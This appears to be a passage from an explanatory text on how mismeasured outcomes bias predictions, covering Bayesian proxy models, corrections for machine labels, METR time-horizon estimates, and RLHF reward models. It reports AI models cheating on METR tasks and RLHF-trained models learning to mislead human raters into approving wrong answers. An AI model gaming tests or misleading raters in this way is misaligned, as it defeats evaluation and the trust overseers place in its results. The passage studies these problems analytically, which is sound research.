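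### Modelling the outcome as hidden

Another approach is to treat the true outcome as a hidden variable and the recorded outcomes as noisy signs of it. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, start by showing how outcome error leads to prediction error. Let f be the best straight line for the recorded outcome Y. The gap Y − f(X) is then uncorrelated with X. The prediction error for the true outcome is

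Y* − f(X) = [Y − f(X)] − u

so its covariance with the predictor is

Cov(X, Y* − f(X)) = −Cov(X, u)

If people with more schooling overstate their earnings by more, the model will therefore tend to overpredict their true earnings. The mean squared error will be at least Cov(X, u)² / Var(X) higher than for a line fitted to true earnings. (The text of the paper defines the error as true minus recorded, but its proofs require recorded minus true, as here.)

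To correct the predictions, the analyst writes one equation for how the hidden outcome depends on the predictors and another for how the record depends on the hidden outcome and the predictors. A Bayesian model also needs a prior for each unknown coefficient, which is a distribution over the values considered plausible before seeing the data. The model combines the priors with the data to estimate each person's hidden outcome. In principle it can combine several proxies, but Mikhaeil and colleagues use one proxy recorded at two dates in one example and a single yes-or-no proxy in another.

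In their example of crime and arrests, X is the level of police enforcement in a neighbourhood, Y* is a person's criminal behaviour and Y is arrests:

Y* = βX + v

Y = αX + γY* + ε

The terms v and ε are random noise. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that average arrests rise by α + βγ for each unit increase in enforcement. If that sum is 0.5, the data are consistent with α = 0.42, β = 0.2 and γ = 0.4, but also with α = 0.5 and β = 0, in which case crime is unrelated to enforcement. Data on arrests at a second date cannot distinguish these cases, because those arrests depend on enforcement in the same way. The analyst needs narrow priors for β and γ based on other knowledge.

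### When the priors are right or wrong

Mikhaeil and colleagues simulated data from these equations and centred the priors for β and γ on their true values. The model predicted criminal behaviour about as well as a regression trained on the behaviour itself, and better than regressions trained on arrests. Its errors were also uncorrelated with police enforcement. The test was close to a best case, because the equations were correct and the priors contained the information that is missing in practice.

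They then replaced the true value of β or γ with a wrong one. Either mistake made the predictions less accurate, but a wrong β had more effect on bias between neighbourhoods, because the model's average prediction at each level of enforcement is the analyst's assumed β times X. If the analyst assumes 0.1 and the truth is 0.2, the model underestimates crime by 0.2 where X is 2 and overestimates it by 0.2 where X is −2. Analysts cannot find the mistake by comparing predictions with the true crime rate, which nobody can observe, so Mikhaeil and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis over a range of plausible values.

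Their test on diabetes is more realistic, because the researchers did not add the errors themselves. An American health survey asked people whether they had been diagnosed with diabetes and also measured their blood sugar. The researchers trained the model on the diagnoses and tested it against the blood-sugar results. In the model, people have diabetes if a hidden severity score is above zero, but are diagnosed only if it passes a higher threshold, which is highest for people without health insurance. The thresholds came from published estimates that 16 per cent of insured and 29 per cent of uninsured diabetics are undiagnosed.

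Regressions on the diagnoses underestimated the risk of diabetes, especially for uninsured people when insurance was a predictor. The hidden-outcome model's predicted risks were close to the observed rates in both groups. The share of people classified correctly rose only from 85.8 to 86.2 per cent, so the model mainly improved the predicted probabilities. The published estimates covered the same country and nearly the same years as the test data, so a health service using estimates from elsewhere would probably get less accurate thresholds.

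### Correcting machine labels with a validated sample

An analyst doesn't need to know how the errors arise if people can measure the outcome properly for a few cases. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) applies this idea to research that uses language models to label large collections of text. A closely related method in machine learning is prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos et al., 2023).

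Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of 10,000 news articles are about health:

1. A language model labels all the articles, and the average label is 0.40.
2. The researcher draws 500 articles at random and reads them. The model wrongly said yes for 40 of them and wrongly said no for 15.
3. In this subsample, the true label therefore averages (40 − 15) / 500 = 0.05 less than the machine label.
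4. The corrected share is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35.

The 95 per cent margin of error is about 0.03, compared with 0.04 if the researcher uses only the 500 articles they read. Without the machine labels, the researcher would have to read about 950 articles to get the smaller margin. The uncorrected estimate has a margin of only 0.01, but it is off by 0.05.

If the model instead made 100 mistakes of the first kind and 75 of the second, the correction would still be 0.05, but the margin of error would grow to about 0.05. The researcher would then do better to ignore the machine labels. The correction removes bias in either case, but the machine labels improve precision only if they are accurate enough.

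In a regression with the machine label as the outcome, the bias is the slope of the machine's error on the predictor. The researcher estimates this slope in the validated sample and subtracts it from the estimated coefficient. (The formula in the December 2025 version of the paper has a plus sign instead of a minus sign, but the text is correct.) The validated sample must be random, because errors on articles chosen for being easy to read may differ from errors on the rest. The correction also reproduces any mistakes in the human labels.

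This step is necessary even when a model is highly accurate. Suppose a model labels 95 per cent of bills in Congress correctly, but all its mistakes are bills from one party wrongly labelled as health bills. If each party sponsors half the bills, these mistakes create a false difference of 10 percentage points between the parties in the share of bills labelled as health bills.

### Machine-made measures in social science

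Ludwig and colleagues asked several OpenAI models to classify 10,000 bills in Congress by policy area, using various prompts. They then regressed the labels on characteristics of each bill's sponsor, such as party. The estimates varied substantially between models and prompts. In a second study, they used five models and nine prompts to label financial headlines from 2019. The label was a predictor of share returns rather than the outcome, and the estimates again differed in size and direction. The models ranged from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5-mini. Stronger models might agree more, but they could still share errors.

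Such variation lets a researcher try prompts until one gives the desired result. With a validated sample, every choice of model and prompt leads to an estimate of the same quantity, although some estimates are noisier.

Trained annotators had already labelled the bills for the Congressional Bills Project, so Ludwig and colleagues could also test the correction on real machine errors. They treated these labels as the truth in simulations and report that corrected estimates are often more precise than estimates from the validated sample alone. This is better evidence than a test with planted errors, although it still depends on the annotators' labels being correct.

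Jiang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *AI Contextual Measurement for Recovering Individual and Group-Level Effects*, used AI to estimate facts about people's jobs from their other answers in a 2022 Chinese survey. They compared the estimates with the same people's own answers on computer use, foreign-language use, working hours and management duties. These measures were predictors, and the outcome was job satisfaction. The AI estimates of weekly hours reproduced the survey's finding that people with longer hours were less satisfied, both between and within occupations. Results were worse when the AI was given only a person's occupation and basic demographics, or when it had to estimate several related measures at once.

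Jiang and colleagues test how closely the survey answers and AI estimates agree, not how accurate either is, because they treat neither as the truth. They compare measures partly by how well each explains job satisfaction, which is informative only if a measure is related to satisfaction solely through the hours actually worked. An AI that estimated hours partly from pay could fail this condition, because pay may affect satisfaction directly.

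Some researchers measure concepts such as novelty by the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that these distances mix the concept with topic and style. Even if the concept could be separated perfectly from topic and style, the squared distance would still be the sum of the conceptual difference and the difference in topic and style. A pair of papers with a conceptual difference of 1 and a topic difference of 9 would score 10, while a pair with differences of 4 and 1 would score 5, despite being further apart conceptually. The paper proposes having a language model rewrite each text without its claims to novelty, then subtracting the rewritten version's score from the original's. This works only if the rewriting leaves the topic and style unchanged.

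### A wrong outcome and a wrong loss

A model can also perform badly because its loss is unsuitable, even if every label is correct. A hospital may consider a missed case of pneumonia 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Developers often build such priorities into training by giving errors on pneumonia cases 99 times the weight. They can instead train with the ordinary loss, estimate the probability q of pneumonia, and apply the priorities afterwards. The hospital then flags a patient for pneumonia if 99q is greater than 1 − q, that is, if q is above 1 per cent.

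*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on chest X-rays and on everyday images, giving one class, the priority class, 99 times the weight of each of the others. Both approaches used the same labels. The table shows averages over five runs. A lower weighted loss is better, as is a higher classification score, which gives more credit for correct answers on the priority class.

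| Priority class | Loss, weighted training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Score, weighted training | Score, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Lung infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

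Adjusting afterwards gave a lower weighted loss in every case than training a model to minimise that loss. The effect on actual classifications was smaller, and it was zero for two of the X-ray classes.

Autor and colleagues attribute the result to the fact that weighting can reduce the benefit of learning. With weights of 99 to 1, the best prediction is 0.96 for a patient with a 20 per cent chance of pneumonia and 0.99 for a patient with a 60 per cent chance. Learning to tell these patients apart therefore reduces the loss very little, so training does little to improve the model's ability to do it. In theory, weighting has the opposite effect when probabilities are extreme. The experiments also used standard training settings, which may suit the ordinary loss better.

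Neither approach can correct a mismeasured outcome. Suppose a group of patients has a 2 per cent chance of pneumonia, but doctors miss 60 per cent of their cases, so only 0.8 per cent are labelled as having it. A model that learns the labels perfectly will wrongly put these patients below the hospital's 1 per cent threshold. Even with a loss that reflects its priorities exactly, the hospital still needs better diagnoses or an estimate of how many cases its doctors miss.

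## How success is scored in tests of AI systems

In most tests of AI models, the outcome is whether the model completed a task, and a program usually decides this by checking the answer. The program can pass a model that broke the task's rules or fail one that solved the task correctly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses pass-or-fail results of this kind as the outcome in a regression. Its widely cited results can therefore be wrong because of the scoring, the shape of the fitted curve, or both.

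### How METR computes a time horizon

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in March 2025. It has three steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and the average time of the successful attempts (a geometric mean) becomes the task's length, t. If no usable human time exists, METR generally relies on an expert's estimate.
2. The AI model attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.
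3. METR fits a logistic curve to these results by maximum likelihood:

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

The 50% time horizon is h, because the probability of success is one half when t equals h. The slope β describes how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 1 has an 80% horizon of 2 hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon of 8 hours describes the difficulty of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It does not mean that a model can work alone for 8 hours. How long a task takes people is only a rough guide to its difficulty. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on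 another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

In the notation used for other regressions, x is the logarithm of task length t, Y is the recorded verdict, and m(x) is the recorded success rate at each length. The model class is the set of logistic curves. If Y* is whether the AI system completed the task within the rules, a verdict that differs from Y* is an outcome error.

### Why a flatter curve gives a longer horizon

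Until March 2026, METR's software fitted its curves with regularization, a penalty that grew with the square of β and made every curve slightly too flat. METR (2026) reports that removing the practical effect of this penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. The penalty had kept the software from finding the best curve in its model class, but the class itself stayed the same, so this was not, strictly speaking, functional-form misspecification.

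The mistake had the largest effect on strong models because the suite contains few tasks that they usually fail. If a model solves 70 per cent of four-hour tasks, a curve through that point with a slope of 1 falls to 50 per cent at 9.3 hours, while one with a slope of 0.6 falls to 50 per cent at 16.4 hours. Results on much longer tasks would show which curve is right, but none of the suite's roughly 230 tasks is longer than 30 hours. METR (2026) had already increased the number of tasks of at least 8 hours from 14 to 31 in January. For weak models, most tasks lie beyond the 50 per cent horizon, so flattening the curve tended to shorten the horizon.

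Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. Suppose a model solves 90 per cent of its easiest tasks. A curve that predicts 99.9 per cent success on them has an average log-likelihood of −0.69 per attempt, compared with −0.33 for a curve that predicts 90 per cent. Maximum likelihood therefore favours a flatter curve, even if it fits the longer tasks less well.

METR demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6, a model with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Changing every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success lowered the 50% horizon to 9 hours, even though the results were better. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

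Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100 per cent. METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on that family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model predicted best. With that curve, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is a little over 8 hours.

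The wrong curve shape can also make the estimated horizon too short. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of tasks lasting 1 to 2 hours and none lasting 2 to 4 hours. Its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes, because the logistic curve could not fit such a sudden drop.

METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. Its estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when it used only unpublished tasks, mainly because the model did very well on a few public ones. A small set of tasks can mislead in other tests too. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that methods for predicting a full benchmark score from a small subset fail for the best models.

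### Errors in the human times

The human times are the predictor, and they are very noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual completion times are within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. As in a straight-line regression, noise in the predictor flattens the fitted relationship, which makes the 50% horizon too long for the strongest models.

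To estimate the size of the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 to about 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation is very uncertain because adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

METR bases its task lengths only on successful human attempts, so a task that defeated many people can appear easier than it was. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

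In the same reanalysis, the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The growth rate is less sensitive because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor adds the same constant to each logarithm and leaves the slope unchanged. An error that is larger for newer models would bias the growth rate. One possible cause of such an error, which ErnestScribbler could not test, is that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people.

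### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
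|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval in the second row is so wide.

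If Y* is whether the model completed the task within the rules, a cheating attempt is a failure, and the standard method scores it correctly. The choice is harder if Y* is whether the model could have completed the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have, and counting it as a success assumes that the model could. Leaving the attempt out assumes that the model would have done about as well as on its other attempts at tasks of similar length.

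Undetected cheating would add false successes under all three treatments. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious attempts, which several people then review. It believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so outcome error may vary between test set-ups.

METR concluded from other evidence, including the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

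### Comparing the scoring with the curve

Counting cheating as success instead of failure multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon by at least 24. The regularization mistake inflated recent horizons by a factor of at most 1.25. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot. At that rate, the factor of 24 corresponds to about 18 months of progress and the factor of 1.25 to about 6 weeks.

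This does not prove that scoring generally matters more than the shape of the curve. The mistake was a single software fault, and METR measured its effect on earlier models. The results from the other curves METR tried differed by a factor of up to about 1.5 for Opus 4.6, but the differences might have been much larger for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The shape of the curve also affects how much scoring changes the estimated horizon. A horizon of 270 hours is nine times the length of the longest possible task in the suite, so estimating it requires extending the curve far beyond the data. Suppose rescoring raises a model's success rate on 16-hour tasks from 45 to 85 per cent. With a slope of 0.6, roughly that of Opus 4.6, the horizon rises from 11 to 288 hours, but with a slope of 1 it rises only from 13 to 91 hours. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

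METR would have to decide how to count the cheating attempts even if it fitted a better curve. If Y* is the model's ability to complete tasks honestly, METR would need new attempts in which the model does not cheat.

### Coding tests that reject correct solutions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model changes the code to fix a reported fault, and automated tests check whether the fix works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems and found that at least 82 of them (59.4 per cent) had tests that rejected correct solutions.

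OpenAI had chosen problems that models often failed to solve. Faulty tests make models fail, so they are likely to be more common among these problems than in the whole benchmark. Suppose 100 of the 500 problems have faulty tests, and models often fail 82 of those and 56 of the other 400. An audit of the 138 problems that models often fail would find faulty tests in 59 per cent of them, compared with 20 per cent in the whole benchmark.

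The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the true share could be higher because the other 362 problems may include more. Models often pass the tests for those 362, so the tests accept some solutions, but they could still reject other correct ones.

If all 82 faulty tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer could score at most 83.6 per cent. The real maximum is probably higher, because a faulty test may accept solutions written in one particular way. A model trained on the original fix could reproduce it and pass such a test, while a more capable model that wrote a different correct solution would fail. The less capable model could then rank higher.

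### When a scoring error looks like the wrong curve

An ordinary logistic curve approaches 100 per cent as tasks get shorter. If the tests reject a tenth of correct solutions at every length and accept no wrong ones, the recorded success rate instead approaches 90 per cent, the ceiling from the misclassification formula. No ordinary logistic curve levels off there, so the outcome error has caused functional-form misspecification.

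In this invented example, a model's true success rate follows a logistic curve with a horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 1. The last column gives the maximum-likelihood fit to the recorded rates, with each task length weighted equally.

| Task length | True success rate | Recorded success rate | Fitted logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75 minutes | 99.6% | 89.6% | 93.6% |
| 15 minutes | 98.5% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
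| 1 hour | 94.1% | 84.7% | 79.7% |
| 4 hours | 80.0% | 72.0% | 67.0% |
| 16 hours | 50.0% | 45.0% | 51.3% |

The fitted 50% horizon is 17.9 hours, longer than the true one, even though the tests lowered every success rate. The failures on short tasks flatten the fitted curve, and the suite has no tasks beyond 16 hours, where success falls faster. The fitted 80% horizon is 58 minutes, while the true one is 4 hours.

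Adding 64-hour tasks, with a true success rate of 20 per cent and a recorded rate of 18 per cent, would reduce the fitted 50% horizon to 10.4 hours. The same scoring error can therefore make the horizon too long or too short, depending on the tasks in the suite.

An analyst who sees the poor fit could give the curve a ceiling of 90 per cent. The curve would then match the recorded rates exactly, but the ceiling might be real, as in the job-change survey. The true horizon, where the model's success rate falls to one half, is 16 hours if the tests wrongly reject a tenth of correct solutions, but 12.8 hours if the model really fails a tenth of the time for reasons unrelated to task length. METR tried a ceiling of 99.5 per cent to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks, which treats those failures as real.

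As with machine-labelled text, people can estimate how often the scoring is wrong by checking a random sample of verdicts by hand, including both passes and failures. OpenAI's audit concentrated on problems that models often failed, which is a good way to find false rejections but would miss many false successes. METR's search for cheating can find false successes but does not cover correct solutions that the tests rejected. METR also checks the tasks, and in its January revision it changed or removed some that had scoring errors, confusing instructions or easy opportunities to cheat.

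### Work without an automatic test

METR found that AI systems performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it relied on automatic scores. If Y* is whether someone could use the work, passing the automatic tests is only a proxy for it.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, also states in its title that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

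Tasks like these avoid the narrow criteria of an automatic test, but their outcome depends on human judgment. Two researchers may disagree about whether an evaluation is useful, and both may overlook a flaw that would appear only when someone tried to use it.

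## Reward models trained on human ratings

When no program can check an answer, AI developers often ask people which of two answers is better and train a model to predict their choices. They then train a language model to produce answers that this predictor scores highly. The first step is a regression, so it can have any of the errors of other regressions. The second step searches for the answers with the highest scores, so it tends to find ones whose scores are too high.

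### A regression on people's choices

Developers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its usual form it has three steps:

1. A language model writes two answers, A and B, to the same prompt, and a rater chooses the better one.
2. Another neural network, the reward model, gives each answer a score, r. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, assuming that P(A chosen) = s(rA − rB), where s(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function.
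3. Developers train the language model to write answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

The equation in the second step is the Bradley–Terry model. It predicts that two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and that an answer scoring 1 point higher than the other wins 73 per cent of the time. The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them.

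In the notation used for other regressions, x is the prompt with its two answers, and the measured outcome Y is whether the rater chose A. The outcome of interest Y* is the choice the rater would make with enough time and knowledge, judging only by the qualities the developer cares about. Careful raters can still disagree, so Y* is also random. The probability that it is A is s applied to the difference in true reward between the answers, where s is a link function whose shape developers assume. The model class contains every reward function the network can represent. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the true human reward generally lies outside this class, so form error is possible even with a large network.

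Developers usually treat disagreement between raters as noise around a fixed preference, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). If the developers are right, averaging enough choices reveals the preference.

### Random slips and a bias toward length

Suppose A is truly worse than B, with a reward difference of −0.5. Careful raters then choose A with probability s(−0.5), or 0.38.

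If raters record the opposite of what they meant in a random 10 per cent of comparisons, A wins with probability 0.9 × 0.38 + 0.1 × 0.62 = 0.40, by the misclassification formula with both rates at 0.1. B still wins most comparisons, so enough data will give the right order, but developers need about 60 per cent more comparisons to establish the order with the same confidence as they would without these errors.

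Now suppose that raters make no accidental errors but favour long answers. Each unit of length adds 0.5 to how good an answer seems, and A is two units longer. The apparent difference is −0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, so they choose A with probability 0.62. More comparisons make the estimate of 0.62 more precise but do not remove the length bias.

A fully flexible reward model will learn the true reward plus 0.5 times the length, because this function reproduces the probability of every choice. The model fits perfectly and predicts new choices as well as any model can, but it ranks the pair wrongly.

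The random slips, by contrast, cause functional-form misspecification. Suppose A is better than B by 1, and B is better than C by 1. With 10 per cent slips, A beats B 68.5 per cent of the time, and B beats C equally often. Each rate implies a difference of 0.78, so A and C should differ by 1.55. But A beats C 80.5 per cent of the time, which implies a difference of only 1.42, so no set of scores matches all three probabilities. If raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores still have the right order. A test of fit can therefore reject a reward model that ranks answers correctly and accept one that ranks them wrongly.

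### What optimisation adds

For a single answer x, it is easier to work on the scale of rewards than of probabilities. Let m*(x) be the true reward, m(x) the reward implied by the raters' choices, and b(x) the difference m(x) − m*(x). Suppose x* has the highest true reward and x′ has the highest learned reward. Then m(x′) is at least as large as m(x*), so

m*(x′) + b(x′) ≥ m*(x*) + b(x*)

Rearranging gives

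m*(x*) − m*(x′) ≤ b(x′) − b(x*)

The true value lost by choosing x′ is at most the difference in bias between the two answers. A bias that raises every score equally costs nothing. In this invented example, the true reward peaks at 400 words, and raters add 0.5 for every 100 words:

| Length in words | True reward m* | Bias b | Learned reward m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 2 | 4.0 |
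| 600 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 800 | 0.0 | 4 | 4.0 |

Optimising the learned reward leads to 600-word answers. The loss is 0.5, and the bound is 3 − 2 = 1. If the original language model wrote only answers of 200 and 400 words, the reward model would rank them all correctly, and its bias would do no visible harm until training produced longer answers.

The same bound holds if b includes estimation error and form error, so optimisation can exploit those too. With limited data, the scores contain random errors, and the highest-scoring answers tend to be ones whose errors raised their scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse scores that equal the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. The average gain in true reward is then the gain in score multiplied by the same factor that shrinks a regression slope when the predictor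 is noisy. If a fifth of the variance in scores is noise, an answer that scores 1 point above the mean is on average 0.8 points better than the mean, so choosing higher scores still gives better answers on average. More data reduces the noise but not a bias that raters share.

### Preferences or mistakes

The extra 0.5 per 100 words may not be a mistake, since some people may want longer answers. The raters' choices reveal only the sum of true reward and bias. The same choices could come from raters who value length and judge perfectly, raters who do not value length but are swayed by it, or raters who prefer short answers but have an even stronger bias toward long ones. This is the same problem as in World A and World B, where the data were identical but the true averages differed.

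In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that preferences generally cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. Behaviour depends on both what people want and how they turn wants into choices, and many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour. In an extreme case, the same choices could come from people who want the opposite of everything they choose and always choose the worst option. Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. The assumption that people want exactly what they choose is simple, and the opposite assumption is barely more complicated, but a realistic account of human biases would be much more complicated than either.

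Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans made a related argument about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour. If the analyst assumes the wrong model of how people choose, the inferred goals can be wrong. For instance, a rater with three minutes to compare two answers may choose the more confident one because there is no time to verify either. An analyst who assumes the rater had unlimited time would conclude that the rater values confidence.

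One reply is to assume that raters choose the better answer more often than the worse one when the difference is obvious. This weak assumption rules out the most extreme explanations, in which raters want the opposite of everything they choose. It resembles the assumption that the two misclassification rates sum to less than 1, but it doesn't settle whether a moderate preference for length is genuine.

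Another reply is that developers can collect evidence besides ordinary choices. They can randomise the order in which raters see two answers, much as surveys assign interviewers at random. If an answer wins 55 per cent of the time when shown first and 45 per cent when shown second, the 10-point gap is rater error. Developers can also give a random group of raters more time. If the effect of an answer's length on raters' choices then falls from 0.5 to 0.1, most of that effect was probably a mistake. This conclusion assumes that choices made with more time are closer to what people really want, which cannot be tested using the choices themselves. The replies make the problem manageable by adding assumptions, but they do not refute the claim that choices alone are insufficient.

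### Experiments with a stand-in for the true reward

To measure the effect of optimisation, researchers need a true reward that they can observe. Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, as a stand-in for human judgment. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

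They optimised partly by reinforcement learning and partly by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. They measured the distance d from the original language model as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score closely followed

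R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more data led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Form error and estimation error would produce these results, and they are the only errors in the experiment, because the labels always agree with the gold model. Citing Armstrong and Mindermann, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between labels and what people intend is another source of over-optimisation, which their experiment leaves out.

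Some training methods adjust the language model directly to the raters' choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall with these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the peak gain in gold reward depends on the amount of data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then chose the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The peak gain grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40 per cent.

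Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with random errors that reversed 33.6 per cent of the labels. The growth pattern persisted, though the curve fitted slightly less well. With the smallest reward model and best-of-n sampling, R² fell from 0.992 to 0.951. This is good evidence that random noise averages out, but the noise was favourable because it was generated from the Bradley–Terry model, so the link function was correct and most errors were on pairs of similar quality.

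Under their theory, the KL limit should also grow roughly in proportion to log M, letting the language model move further from its original behaviour as M grows. This assumes that raters' choices depend only on true reward and chance. With the length bias in the table above, unlimited data would reveal m exactly, and full optimisation would still produce 600 words rather than 400.

### More accurate judges can train worse writers

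Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy on held-out choices. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested whether this accuracy predicts how well the model works in training. They studied creative writing, with language models as judges. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The gold standard was a judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories labelled by users' votes.

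The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did on held-out pairs of human-written stories, at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the gold judge rated the writers trained by the verdict-only judges higher. With 4-billion-parameter models, the writer trained by the verdict-only judge peaked at an Elo rating (based on wins in pairwise comparisons) of 961, while the writer trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501.

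Average accuracy on a fixed set of stories therefore did not show which judge was safer to optimise. A judge with few errors can still do harm if the writer learns to produce the stories it overrates.

The result is weaker evidence about which judge is better by human standards. The gold judge agreed with Reddit votes on only 79 per cent of held-out pairs, and votes are themselves a proxy for quality. The gold judge also gives verdicts without reasoning, so it may share some errors with the verdict-only judges. The two groups of judges differed in training method as well as format, and a limited follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. Raychev and colleagues therefore present the ranking as specific to their gold judge.

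### When training misleads the raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when human raters are wrong, which experiments with a gold model cannot show. The researchers used tasks with known correct answers, so they could compare true correctness with human approval and with the reward used in training. In one task, a model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answer, which raters had three minutes to judge. In the other, the model wrote programs, and raters had ten minutes.

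The researchers trained two models on the questions, one with rewards learned from general preferences and the other with rewards learned from judgments of similar arguments. They trained a third model on programming and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study mostly relied on a few simple tests. Raters approved more of each model's answers after training, but correctness barely improved.

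| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Rater error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The last column is the misclassification rate a0, measured on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. If the figures are right, training changed the measurement error, so a correction based on the rate before training would have been badly wrong afterwards.

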